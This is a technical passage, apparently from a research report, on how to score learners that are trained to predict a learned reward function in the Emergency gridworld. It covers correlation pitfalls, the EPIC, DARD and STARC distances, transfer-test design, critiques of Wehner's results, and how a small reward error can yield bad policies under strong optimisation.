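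A high correlation can also come from a single feature that accounts for most of the spread in the test rewards. Suppose an invented test set contains three-step stretches scored with Emergency's true reward. Half of the stretches contain one rescue, for an average reward of 3.33. A quarter are spent entirely on the extinguisher, for an average of 1, and the rest earn nothing. A learner that predicts reward from rescues alone would score a correlation of 0.97, but it could not tell which of the stretches without a rescue earned more. Computing the score separately for stretches with and without a rescue would reveal this failure, and reporting the standard deviation of the test rewards would help readers interpret any single correlation.

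### EPIC

Researchers have designed distances between reward functions that ignore differences in shaping as well as scale. They developed these distances mainly to compare a learned reward function with the true one, which is rarely available. An evaluator can still use them to score a learner, because the target is the learned reward function itself, which the evaluator can run on any input.

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which has three steps:

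1. Canonicalise both functions, which means converting each one to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions of it.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two standard forms on a sample of transitions. A transition is a state, an action and the state that follows.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement.

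The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. The first term in the brackets is the discounted average reward for moves out of s′, the second is the average reward for moves out of s, and the third is an overall average that removes any constant.

To see why shaping cancels out, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. It also adds γ²m − γΦ(s′) through the first term in the brackets, Φ(s) − γm through the second and γm − γ²m through the third. These four contributions sum to zero, so a reward function and its shaped version have the same standard form. The correlation in the next step removes differences in scale.

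If the sample of transitions covers everything the best policies for two reward functions would do, a small EPIC distance between the functions guarantees low regret. Regret is the return lost by following the best policy for one reward function when return is measured by the other. Gleave and colleagues also compared EPIC distances with training results in a maze. A reward function learned from preferences was 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on it scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 of policies trained on the true reward. A reward function learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that produced the reward function in Emergency, was 0.78 from the true reward, and policies trained on it scored −30.7.

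The coverage condition matters because an evaluator who samples only expert behaviour can miss a serious error in a reward function. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except for a false goal in a part of the maze that agents seldom visit. Its distance from the true reward was close to zero on transitions from an expert and 0.02 on transitions from random movement, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which reached the false goal more often. Policies trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the worst of the other reward functions.

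### What DARD and STARC change

Because EPIC draws states independently, it requires rewards for moves that can't happen. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network has never trained on such moves, so its output for them may be meaningless.

Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) differs from EPIC only in the averages used in the standard form. It uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could actually follow, whereas EPIC draws them from anywhere. In the bouncing-balls task, a network trained to imitate the shaped reward produced policies as good as those from the shaped reward itself. The network's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about what two unrelated functions would get, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In the robot-arm task, policies trained on a function learned from preferences scored 33, and those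 trained on the imitation network scored 82. By EPIC, the function learned from preferences was still slightly closer to the true reward, while by DARD the imitation network was closer.

DARD relies on the environment behaving the same way after the test. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because comparing each reward with its neighbours then leaves little but noise. This happens, for example, when a robot moves in tiny steps and earns more the closer it gets to a goal. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret guarantee for DARD.

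Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, propose a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). These also treat reward functions as equivalent if they differ only in how they divide an action's expected reward among its possible outcomes. On a slippery floor where a step is equally likely to end on the left or the right, rewards of 0 and 2 for the two outcomes have the same effect on policies as a reward of 1 for each. The version that Skalse and colleagues recommend for large environments uses the standard form

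c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is drawn from the states that action a can lead to, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is how much better or worse action a is than that policy's usual behaviour. The evaluator divides each standard form by its overall size to remove scale, then measures how far apart the two are.

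A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order; agreeing on the best policy is not enough. A small distance also guarantees that regret is low relative to the range of available returns, and a large distance guarantees that regret is high for some pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC provides neither guarantee. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, and the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance.

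The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and estimates from samples can be far off. In the robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct distance is zero. The estimate for the reward with its sign reversed was 1.71. The order was still sensible, so the estimates could show which of several learners came closest to the true reward, but not whether its distance from that reward was small.

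### Using these distances on a learner

All three distances need a prediction for each transition. The network in Wehner and colleagues' test can't supply these, because it takes the features of two whole stretches and predicts averages. Using the same pairs and labels, an evaluator could instead train a learner that predicts a reward for each transition and averages those predictions over the stretch.

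| Distance | Transitions the evaluator must score with both functions | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Moves between any two states, including impossible ones | A sample of states and actions |
| DARD | Moves that are possible or nearly so | A model that predicts the next state |
| STARC | Possible moves | A simulator to sample from, and an estimate of V for each function |

EPIC is a poor fit for a learner trained on explanations because it requires both the learner and the learned reward function to score impossible moves. A disagreement on those moves is weak evidence of whether the explanations worked. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), the exact calculation also needs every transition, which is feasible only in small environments, so most evaluators would have to estimate the distance from a sample. DARD and STARC suit Emergency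 better, since the simulator is available and its rules don't change. None of the distances is practical with a human learner, who would have to score thousands of single steps.

### Matching the score to the question

Squared error is the right score when the learner needs to predict the actual rewards, for instance because an engineer wants to flag any behaviour that earns less than 2. It is easiest to interpret alongside the error from always guessing the average reward, because a learner that does no better than this has learned nothing useful about the numbers, whatever the scale of the rewards.

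If the aim is to predict which behaviour the function rewards more, pairwise accuracy measures success directly for two stretches from the same starting state, and rank correlation does so for a longer list. Both scores depend on the reward given within each stretch, including any that shaping gives in advance.

To predict the optimal policy, an evaluator needs a score that removes shaping and keeps relative sizes. STARC is the best supported of the three distances, and DARD is an alternative when V is too difficult to estimate. Pearson correlation is a reasonable substitute only if games have a fixed length and the reward contains little shaping. Games in Emergency have a fixed length, but the evaluator would have to check for shaping, for example by recomputing the correlation after putting both functions into standard form.

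## Testing on trajectories unlike the explanations

A learner's score depends on the trajectories used to test it. The easiest test is to hold back some of the explanations, train the learner on the rest and test it on those held back. This checks whether the learner has learned anything, but it can't show which explanation method is best. A learner can also pass without being able to predict the reward for any other kind of behaviour.

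### Own and combined test sets

Wehner calls a test set "own" if it contains unseen pairs from the same generator as the training pairs. Suppose two learners train on pairs from different generators, and learner A scores higher on its own test set than learner B does on its own. A's explanations may have taught it more, or A's test pairs may be easier to predict.

A hypothetical generator for Emergency shows how testing on a generator's own kind of pairs can mislead. In every pair it makes, the player stands on the fire extinguisher in one stretch and wanders through an empty part of the building in the other. A single rule predicts these rewards, so the learner would score close to 1 on new pairs of the same kind without having learned anything about how the function rewards rescues. If the generator's pairs covered both rescues and the extinguisher, the test would be harder and the score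 might be lower. Testing on each generator's own kind of pairs therefore favours narrow explanations. Wehner found something similar with a linear model as the learner. Random's pairs gave the highest scores on own test sets and the lowest on a shared one, and Wehner thinks this is probably because they are easier to predict.

Wehner's "combined test set" contains 200 unseen pairs each from MCTO, DaC and Random. Every learner predicts the rewards for all 600, so any easy pairs are in every learner's test.

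Results on test pairs similar to the training pairs are still worth reporting. If a learner does badly even on these, the features may be inadequate or the training may have failed, and a low score on unfamiliar pairs would then be weak evidence about the explanations.

### Results in Emergency

Wehner trained ten networks on each generator's 800 pairs and measured the Pearson correlation between their predictions and the learned rewards.

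| Training pairs | Own test set, both tasks | Combined set, contrastive task | Combined set, single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTO | at least 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DaC | at least 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Random | at least 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The generators did not differ significantly on their own test sets. On the combined set, MCTO came first and Random came last by a wide margin. A straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for 36% of the variance in the rewards when the correlation is 0.60, and about 2% when it is 0.15.

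Wehner also lists how far each score dropped between the two test sets, but some of these drops don't fit the scores. Random's drops are 0.64 on the contrastive task and 0.79 on the single task. Adding 0.79 to Random's combined score of 0.31 gives a correlation of 1.10 on the networks' own test sets, which is impossible. If the two drops are listed in the wrong order, the own-set scores are 0.94 and 0.95, which is about right. MCTO's drop of 0.33 on the single task implies an own-set score of 0.93, slightly below the stated minimum. A few networks did very badly on their own test sets and pulled some averages below the 25th percentile, which might explain small mismatches like this one. The scores in the table are safer to rely on than the drops.

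MCTO's lead over DaC is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so it is unlikely to come from lucky starting weights. But the ten networks for each generator differed only in their random starting weights and all trained on the same 800 pairs, so the test doesn't show that MCTO would lead again with a fresh set of 800 pairs from each generator.

### Familiar pairs in the combined set

Wehner and colleagues leave out the own-set scores in their later paper and report only the combined ones. They conclude that the network can generalise to out-of-distribution examples, meaning examples unlike those it trained on. But a third of the combined set comes from the generator that made the learner's training pairs, and neither the thesis nor the paper gives separate scores for the other two thirds.

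This familiar third can have a large effect on the correlation. Suppose the rewards have the same average and spread in all three parts of the test, and a learner predicts this third perfectly but cannot predict the rest, so it gives every other pair the average reward. Its correlation over the whole set is √(1/3), or 0.58, which is almost as high as MCTO's 0.59 and 0.60.

A real network probably wouldn't give the same prediction for every unfamiliar pair. If its predictions had the same average and spread in all three parts, as the rewards do, the combined correlation would be the average of the three separate correlations. A combined correlation of 0.60, with 0.95 on the familiar third, would then mean an average correlation of a little over 0.4 on the other two, which would be evidence of transfer. The combined score is compatible both with this case and with one where the network gives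 the same prediction for every unfamiliar pair.

The familiar third also counts for more when its rewards vary more. As long as the three parts have the same average reward, the learner that guesses the average for unfamiliar pairs scores

ρ = √(variance within its own third / total variance across the three thirds)

MCTO and DaC choose pairs partly for a large gap in reward, so suppose that the gaps have a variance of 4 in their pairs and 1 in Random's. Learners that can predict the gaps only in their own generator's pairs would score 0.67 for MCTO and DaC and 0.33 for Random. Random would look half as informative as the others, although none of the three learners had learned anything that transfers to another generator's pairs.

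Removing each learner's own pairs from its test would not fix the comparison, because the tests would still differ and one might be easier. MCTO's learner would be tested on pairs from DaC and Random, and DaC's learner on pairs from MCTO and Random.

The unfamiliar pairs also have limited variety. Every pair in the combined set starts from a state that the same policy reached during a game, and even Random's pairs contain random actions only in the counterfactual. Wehner acknowledges that relying on the policy keeps the explanations close to its behaviour, and the test has the same limitation.

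### How pooling changes a correlation

A correlation calculated across several groups can be very different from the correlation within each group. Suppose two learners are each tested on three stretches from source A and three from source B.

| Learner | Rewards in A | Predictions in A | Rewards in B | Predictions in B | Correlation within each source | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
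| Offset | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Coarse | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 12, 11, 12 | 0 | 0.98 |

The offset learner ranks the stretches perfectly within each source, but its predictions for B are all too high by 4. The gap between the two sources accounts for 24/28 of the total squared variation in its predictions, but the rewards have no such gap, so the pooled correlation falls to 0.38. Something like this could happen in Emergency if a learner trained on MCTO's short stretches consistently overestimated the rewards of Random's longer ones.

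The coarse learner has learned only that stretches from B earn about 10 more than stretches from A. Its predictions are unrelated to the rewards within either source, but the gap between the sources is so large that the pooled correlation is still 0.98. Similarly, a learner in Emergency might learn that rewards tend to be higher early in a game, when more people need rescuing, but be unable to predict which of two early stretches earned more.

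Whether the offset matters depends on how people will use the explanations. Someone comparing a stretch from A with one from B needs the learner to get the gap between the sources right, so the offset learner's low score is appropriate. The gap doesn't matter if they only compare two continuations from the same starting state, and the score within each source is then more relevant. Reporting the correlation and the average error separately for each source would give both kinds of user what they need.

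### A score for every combination of sources

A better design is to train a learner on each source of pairs and test it separately on every source. Some sources should be unrelated to the explanation methods. The correlations below are invented. "New policy" means pairs from a policy not used to make the explanations, and "exploits" means behaviour that earns a high learned reward without doing what the designers wanted.

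| Trained on | Tested on MCTO | Tested on DaC | Tested on Random | Tested on new policy | Tested on exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTO | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| DaC | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| New policy | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Exploits | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Scores in the same column come from the same test pairs, so an evaluator can compare them directly. MCTO's learner has an advantage in the MCTO column, and DaC's learner has one in the DaC column. Neither has an advantage in the other three columns, and DaC's learner does better in all of them. If the three generators were the only sources, the Random column would be the only neutral one for comparing MCTO with DaC.

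The diagonal shows how well a learner does when it trains and tests on the same source, which helps in judging the other scores. The learner trained on exploits reaches only 0.50 on new exploits, so the features or the number of examples must limit what any learner can do there. Random's 0.40 on exploits is therefore better than it looks. MCTO's 0.20 on Random's pairs is poor, because a learner trained on such pairs reaches 0.95.

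In this invented case, the best explanation method depends on the purpose, which an average over the whole table would hide. DaC's pairs would be best for predicting how the function will reward a new policy. Random's pairs would be better for finding loopholes, although they have the lowest scores on MCTO, DaC and new-policy pairs.

Reporting separate scores requires more test pairs. The standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n, where n is the number of independent test pairs. For a correlation of 0.6, this is about 0.045 with 200 pairs and 0.02 with 1,000. A difference of 0.06, like the one between MCTO and DaC on the contrastive task, would be hard to detect with 200 pairs. MCTO takes about 15 seconds per pair, so 1,000 more would take around four hours. Making several training sets with each generator would also show how much the results depend on which pairs the learner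 received.

Each generator makes one pair from each game, so the evaluator should reserve the same games for testing with every generator. Otherwise, the same game could supply a training pair from MCTO and a test pair from DaC. The learner trained on MCTO's pairs would then have already seen part of a game used to test it, which could distort the table.

Wehner rescales each feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the set of pairs. In a transfer test, the evaluator should calculate both values from the training pairs and use them for every test source. If the evaluator rescaled each source separately, a stretch of average length would get a value of 0 in every source. The learner then couldn't use length to tell an average Random stretch from an average MCTO stretch, even though Random's stretches are much longer.

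### Choosing what to test on

Wehner says an ideal test set would cover most of the situations the reward function could face. This is hard even in Emergency, where there are more than eight million ways to place seven people on 36 squares. The evaluator has to take a sample, and a random one could consist mostly of situations that will never matter. It makes more sense to choose shifts (changes from the training pairs) that are likely to occur when people use the reward function.

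Learned reward functions are usually used to train policies, so the test should include behaviour from a policy whose trajectories were not used to produce the explanations. An evaluator could train one on the same learned reward function from a different random initialisation and save copies at several stages. The early copies would perform poorly and the later ones well, and the reward function has to guide training at every stage. A policy trained on the true reward would add competent behaviour that does not depend on the learned function's mistakes.

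Fully random behaviour is easy to add. Many policies act almost at random early in training, and random actions lead to states that a skilled policy avoids. Both stretches in each pair should consist of random actions and start from states reached by random play, so that the pairs differ from the Random generator's.

New layouts test whether the explanations remain useful when someone moves the reward function to a different environment. Emergency already randomises the positions of the player, people and obstacles, so another random game would not count as a distribution shift. The evaluator could crowd all seven people into one corner or use obstacles to divide the building in two. Moving the extinguisher would also require changing the features, because they measure time on the extinguisher as time in the bottom right corner. The correct answer is still whatever the learned reward function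 outputs, even if that output makes no sense in the new layout.

Rare states have to be sampled deliberately because ordinary play produces few of them. Kalra and Brown found the flaw in their CartPole reward only by starting the cart at the edge of the track. In Emergency, an evaluator could count how often the policy's games reach each combination of player position and number of people remaining, then start test stretches from the least common combinations. MCTO's and DaC's pairs tend to start early in the game, so its late stages are also worth testing separately.

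The most important trajectories for safety are those that exploit the reward function. In Emergency, the true reward is available, so an evaluator could search for stretches with the largest value of

learned reward − true reward

after putting both rewards on the same scale. MCTO's tree search could do this with the difference in place of its usual quality value. Where no true reward exists, people would have to look through high-scoring trajectories and pick out the bad ones. The opposite error, a low reward for good behaviour, is also worth including. Wehner noticed situations in which the learned function did not value using the extinguisher, and a learner that understood the function should predict this.

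The network takes two stretches at a time, so each of these sources must supply pairs. To get a pair, the evaluator can return the simulator to a chosen state and record two different continuations from it. Wehner and colleagues point out that some environments can't return to an earlier state. In those environments, the evaluator would need a learner that predicts the reward of one trajectory at a time.

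### Measuring the size of a shift

A transfer score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the test trajectories differ from the training ones. A correlation of 0.60 would be disappointing on nearly identical behaviour but impressive on behaviour that has little in common with the explanations.

An evaluator can measure the difference by finding the training stretch closest to each test stretch and averaging these distances. Wehner and colleagues already have a suitable distance, based on the player's position, the actions taken and the positions of the people. Dividing the average for a new source of trajectories by the average for the original test set gives a ratio that is about 1 when there is no shift. If the average distance were 2 for the original test set, 3 for a new policy and 8 for exploits, the ratio would be 1.5 for the new policy and 4 for the exploits.

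Another way is to train a classifier to distinguish training stretches from test stretches using the 46 features. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% on new stretches means the classifier can't distinguish them, and 100% means it always can. This method is easy to apply in environments where nobody has designed a distance measure. But if two test sources both give 100% accuracy, it can't show which is further from the training data, and it misses any difference the features don't record.

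The evaluator should also report the average and spread of the learned rewards in each source. Comparing average lengths and starting times takes almost no work and would already show that Random's pairs differ greatly from those of MCTO and DaC.

None of these measures can replace choosing the shifts by their relevance, because a small change in the input can change the reward a lot. In Michaud and colleagues' grid, adding one goal block lowered the reward from nearly 1 to nearly 0, even though a distance based on the whole image would have been very small.

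## What a transfer result does and does not show

The networks trained on MCTO's pairs predicted new MCTO pairs almost perfectly but reached a correlation of only about 0.6 on the combined test set. Wehner and colleagues conclude that a network can learn some general facts about the reward function from the pairs, but not others. But the correlation could also be 0.6 if the pairs were excellent and the features were poor, or if the network had trained badly. High scores are ambiguous too, because a learner can predict rewards well for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

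### Possible causes of the 0.6 ceiling

Wehner suggests six causes. The network may have learned imperfectly or needed more pairs. The features may have discarded relevant details, the pairs may have missed some situations, and the reward function itself may be noisy. Pairs of trajectories may also be unable to convey everything about a reward function. The later paper leaves out imperfect learning and the limits of the format. Neither version tests which cause is responsible, although the next step depends on it. If the network needed more pairs, making them would only take computing time, whereas a limit of the format would be a reason to try another kind of explanation.

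The number of pairs is the easiest cause to test. An evaluator could train networks on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 pairs from the same generator and plot their scores on other generators' pairs. MCTO would need about ten hours to make the extra 2,400 pairs. If the scores are still rising at 3,200, the original networks had too few examples, but if they are flat, more pairs of the same kind won't help.

The network's settings could also limit how well it transfers. Wehner chose the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) by cross-validation, in which a network trains on four fifths of the pairs and predicts the rest. This favours settings that work on pairs from the same generator. Stronger regularisation might slightly reduce accuracy on those pairs but improve transfer. The evaluator could test this by choosing the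 settings that score best on a second generator's pairs and keeping a third generator for the final test.

The evaluator could test the features by adding something they leave out, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, or by giving a network the full contents of the grid at every step.

By noise, Wehner means that the reward function often gives different rewards to apparently similar situations. The function is a neural network that returns the same number whenever it receives the same input, so this noise is really sensitivity to details that seem irrelevant. An evaluator could measure it by making groups of nearly identical states, for instance by moving one distant person by one square, and recording how much the reward varies within each group. If that variation makes up a share v of the total variance, a learner that ignores those details can't score above

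ρ = √(1 − v)

For this to explain a ceiling of 0.6, v would have to be 64%.

If the problem is instead poor coverage, meaning that the pairs miss some situations, the network's errors should grow with the distance between a test stretch and the nearest training stretch. The evaluator could also replace some of the 800 pairs with pairs from the missing situations. An improvement would suggest that coverage was the problem, because the number of pairs stayed the same.

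The format gives only the average reward for each stretch, which hides how reward varies from step to step. A five-step stretch with an average reward of 2 may have earned 10 on one step and nothing on the others, or 2 on every step. The evaluator could show one learner the averages and another the per-step rewards for the same stretches. If the second learner transfers much better, the averaging is limiting transfer. A comparison with unpaired stretches would test the pairing separately.

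### What the own-set scores rule out

Wehner's results already narrow the list. The networks' correlations of at least 0.95 on their own test sets leave at most about 10% of the variance in the rewards unexplained, while a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64%. Both tests used the same features, reward function and type of network. Missing features and noise can therefore account for at most about a tenth of the variance on any generator's own pairs.

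Suppose an evaluator ran each of the 600 combined test pairs through the network trained on that pair's generator. Together, the three networks should score close to 0.95, provided each gets the general level of its rewards right as well as their order. They would use the same 46 features to predict the same reward function, so neither the features nor the noise limits the score on this test to 0.6.

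Inadequate features could still be why a single network fails to transfer. Suppose the reward function penalises standing next to an obstacle, but none of the features records this. In DaC's pairs, the player might often take detours around obstacles, so a network could use the number of walking steps as a substitute for the missing feature and predict those pairs well. In Random's pairs, the player walks aimlessly, so the number of walking steps is a poor indicator of obstacles, and the network's predictions would fail. An evaluator who saw only the high own-set score would think the features were adequate.

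The missing experiment is to train one network on pairs from all three generators, once with 800 pairs in total, to match the original networks, and once with all 2,400. If the network scores about 0.95 on every generator's pairs after training on only 800, each generator's pairs were too narrow on their own. If it reaches that score only with 2,400, the number of pairs also matters. If it stays well below 0.95 with 2,400, the network can't fit all three generators' pairs with one rule, and the features are the most likely cause.

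A network that succeeds on the mixture could still have learned a separate rule for each generator. MCTO's stretches are much shorter than Random's, and length is one of the features, so the network could use length to select a rule. It would then be no better than the patchwork. Training on two generators and testing on the third would reveal this, because the network would have no rule for the third.

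### Success for the wrong reason

A learner that scores 0.9 on several unfamiliar sources may owe part of that score to prior knowledge. A person or a language model would guess that rescuing people from a burning building earns a reward, whereas a network that starts from random weights has no such knowledge. The score of a learner that receives no explanations shows how accurate such guesses are. A more demanding control is to produce explanations for a second reward function that penalises rescues. A learner that relies on the explanations should then predict low rewards for rescues, while one that relies on common sense will still predict high ones.

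Another possibility is that the rewards are easy to predict. If they depend mostly on how many people still need rescuing, almost any set of labelled examples would teach a learner enough to score well. The evaluator can check this by training a learner on the same pairs but giving it only a few crude features, such as the length of the stretch, its starting time and the number of people remaining. If this learner also scores 0.9, the test can't show that the explanations taught anything subtle.

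A network's score may also come mostly from the features it is given rather than from the explanations. In Emergency, the features include everything needed to compute the true average reward. An evaluator can therefore calculate a baseline that uses no explanations by correlating true reward with learned reward across the test stretches. If the baseline is 0.6, a network that also scores 0.6 may have learned the true reward and nothing about where the learned function departs from it. Training a network without the rescue and extinguisher features would show how much it depends on them.

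Partial correlation separates knowledge of the task from knowledge of the learned function's mistakes. Let p be the learner's prediction, r the learned reward and t the true reward. The correlation between p and r after removing what t explains is

ρ(p, r | t) = (ρ_pr − ρ_pt ρ_rt) / √((1 − ρ_pt²)(1 − ρ_rt²))

Suppose the learner's predictions correlate at 0.60 with the learned reward and 0.75 with the true reward, and the two rewards correlate at 0.80. The partial correlation between the predictions and the learned reward, controlling for the true reward, is then zero, because its numerator is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0. The learner has a respectable transfer score, but its predictions contain no linear information about how the learned reward differs from the true one.

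Wehner found that the learned function often gave a higher reward when the player stood on a trapped person's square, even when this had no apparent benefit. The network could have picked this up, because one of the features counts the steps spent at distance zero from the nearest person. This mistake would make a good direct test. An evaluator could make pairs in which the player stands on a person in one stretch and beside them in the other, then check whether the network predicts the difference.

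### A linear learner reverses the ranking

Wehner repeated the comparison with linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. On the combined test set, DaC's pairs now gave the best scores on both tasks. MCTO came second and Random last.

The thesis gives the range of these scores as "0.6−0.38", while the later paper gives 0.1 to 0.4. The thesis figure may be a misprint for 0.06 to 0.38, because a score of 0.6 would equal the best network's, and Wehner says the linear models did significantly worse than the networks. On their own test sets, the linear models scored between 0.65 and 0.9.

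Wehner treats the reversal as fairly weak evidence because the linear models predicted poorly, but accepts that MCTO may not be the best choice for every learner. Linear regression has a single best solution, which training tends to reach from any starting point, so the very similar scores across linear models with different starting weights are no reason for extra confidence in the ranking.

The reversal may come from the way the rewards are averaged. Under the true reward, a rescue adds 10 to the total, so it adds 3.3 to the average of a three-step stretch, 2 to that of a five-step stretch and 1.4 to that of a seven-step stretch. A linear model has to give every rescue the same value. If it trains on MCTO's short stretches, it will tend to overvalue rescues in Random's much longer ones. DaC's stretches are between the two in length, so a model trained on them would make smaller errors in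 both directions. An evaluator could test this by dividing the counts of rescues and extinguisher steps by the length of the stretch before giving them to the linear model. If MCTO then came first, the reversal would have been a side effect of how the features record events.

Wehner also trained a separate linear model for each task, whereas each network learned both tasks together. Training a separate network for each task would show whether this difference contributed to the reversal.

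Until someone runs these checks, the result in favour of MCTO applies to one type of network trained on 800 pairs. It doesn't show that MCTO's pairs contain more information for learners in general.

### Tuning a method on its own test

MCTO and DaC also had an advantage over Random before the main comparison began. To choose the weights in the quality value, Wehner and colleagues tried 30 random sets of weights, making 1,000 pairs with each set and training ten networks on each batch of pairs. In the main comparison, they scored the winning sets by the measure they had used to pick them.

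Random's only adjustable setting was the chance of stopping at each step. Wehner and colleagues chose that setting by its effect on the quality value, which barely changed. MCTO and DaC therefore had 30 attempts to do well on the measure that decided the comparison, while Random had none.

The best of 30 sets of weights may also have scored highest partly by luck. If all 30 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would be about two standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.03, that would be 0.06, as large as MCTO's lead over DaC on the contrastive task. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between MCTO and Random, which would require a standard deviation of at least 0.14. Some of the luck should also disappear if MCTO makes new pairs from new games after the weights are fixed, but the thesis does not say whether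 the games were new.

It is also unclear which weights DaC used. The main text gives one set as the most informative for both generators. According to the appendix, that set was best for MCTO on the contrastive task, but DaC did best on that task with a different set. The same set was best for both generators only on the single task. If DaC used the weights in the main text, it was at a disadvantage on the contrastive task.

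The combined test set may favour the tuned generators further. MCTO and DaC both search for pairs with a high quality value, and both tend to start earlier in the game than Random. For a network trained on MCTO's pairs, one third of the test set therefore comes from the same generator and another third is probably similar, while for a network trained on Random's pairs, two thirds comes from generators that work very differently.

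A fairer comparison would give Random 30 attempts too, for example with different stopping chances and starting times, and choose its best version by informativeness. All three generators would then make their final pairs from games not used for tuning. Reporting the average score across all 30 sets of weights would also help, because someone who uses MCTO without tuning it should expect a score closer to that average than to the best result.

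### Simplified models that diverge on new data

A learner that predicts a reward function well is a stand-in for it, and research on language models shows how such stand-ins can be misleading. Researchers often simplify a model to make it easier to interpret. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified part of each of the small Transformers they studied, the type of network behind modern language models, and checked whether the simplified version still behaved like the original.

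Their first networks learned to close brackets in the right order. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks solved new examples of familiar patterns perfectly and unfamiliar patterns almost perfectly. They were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

A Transformer uses attention to determine which earlier symbols matter for the next prediction, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the symbols. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to the few dimensions along which they varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but on unfamiliar patterns it made many mistakes that the original did not. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled unfamiliar patterns.

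Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the network attend only to the highest-scoring symbol, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar data therefore did not mean matching it on another.

The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks that they trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. In one case, simplifying a single attention component cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and 61% for the other languages. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because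 other clues in human-written code help the network predict the brackets.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for these gaps. The data used to simplify the network may not include the situations that matter later. More varied data could help with that. Or a feature may account for so little of the variation in the data that the simplification discards it, even though the network needs it in unfamiliar situations. More data would not necessarily solve this second problem. They compare it to early research on the retina, which used images of simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have revealed what the cells do.

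The learner in Emergency faces both problems. Its training pairs cover a limited range of play, and a behaviour that rarely affects the reward in those pairs contributes little to the training loss. The learner also has less in common with its target than the simplified Transformers had with theirs, because they kept most of the original network, whereas the learner starts from scratch and is trained only on features and rewards. It might therefore diverge from its target even more than they did, although the bracket experiments can't show this because they used small models and simplified one component at a time.

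The attention experiment gives particular reason for caution with reward functions. In a new building, a learner that has picked up "rescues are good" may make sensible predictions while the learned reward function gives absurd rewards. An engineer who reads the learner's predictions as a description of the function would miss this fault, which only the function's own outputs in the new building can reveal.

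### Small average errors and bad policies

A score can be nearly perfect despite an error that matters when someone trains a policy on the reward. Suppose a learned reward function gives 3 for a stretch of play with a rescue, 1 for wandering and 4 for standing on a trapped person. The true reward is the same for the first two but 0 for the third. The test contains equal numbers of rescue and wandering stretches, plus a few in which the player stands on someone.

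| Share of test stretches spent standing on a person | Mean squared error | Pearson correlation | True reward of the policy that the learned function favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.99 | 0 |

Making the mistake rarer in the test improves both scores but does not change the policy. The policy still always stands on people, because that earns the highest learned reward. It loses 3 points compared with rescuing, the largest possible loss in this example.

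The same calculation applies to a learner taught with explanations to predict the learned function, because both scores stay the same if the two sets of rewards are swapped. A learner that predicts 3, 1 and 0 would have a correlation of 0.99 with the learned function in the second row, but it would wrongly predict that training produces a policy that rescues people.

The damage depends on how strongly the policy is optimized for reward. Suppose someone draws n random stretches from the second test and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, instead of training a policy.

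| Stretches drawn | Chance that at least one involves standing on a person | Average true reward of the chosen stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.97 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.71 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A light search helps because it finds rescues. Beyond about 400 draws, the search does worse on average than choosing a stretch at random. The reward function is the same throughout, so an evaluator can't use its average error to predict when a search will start to do harm.

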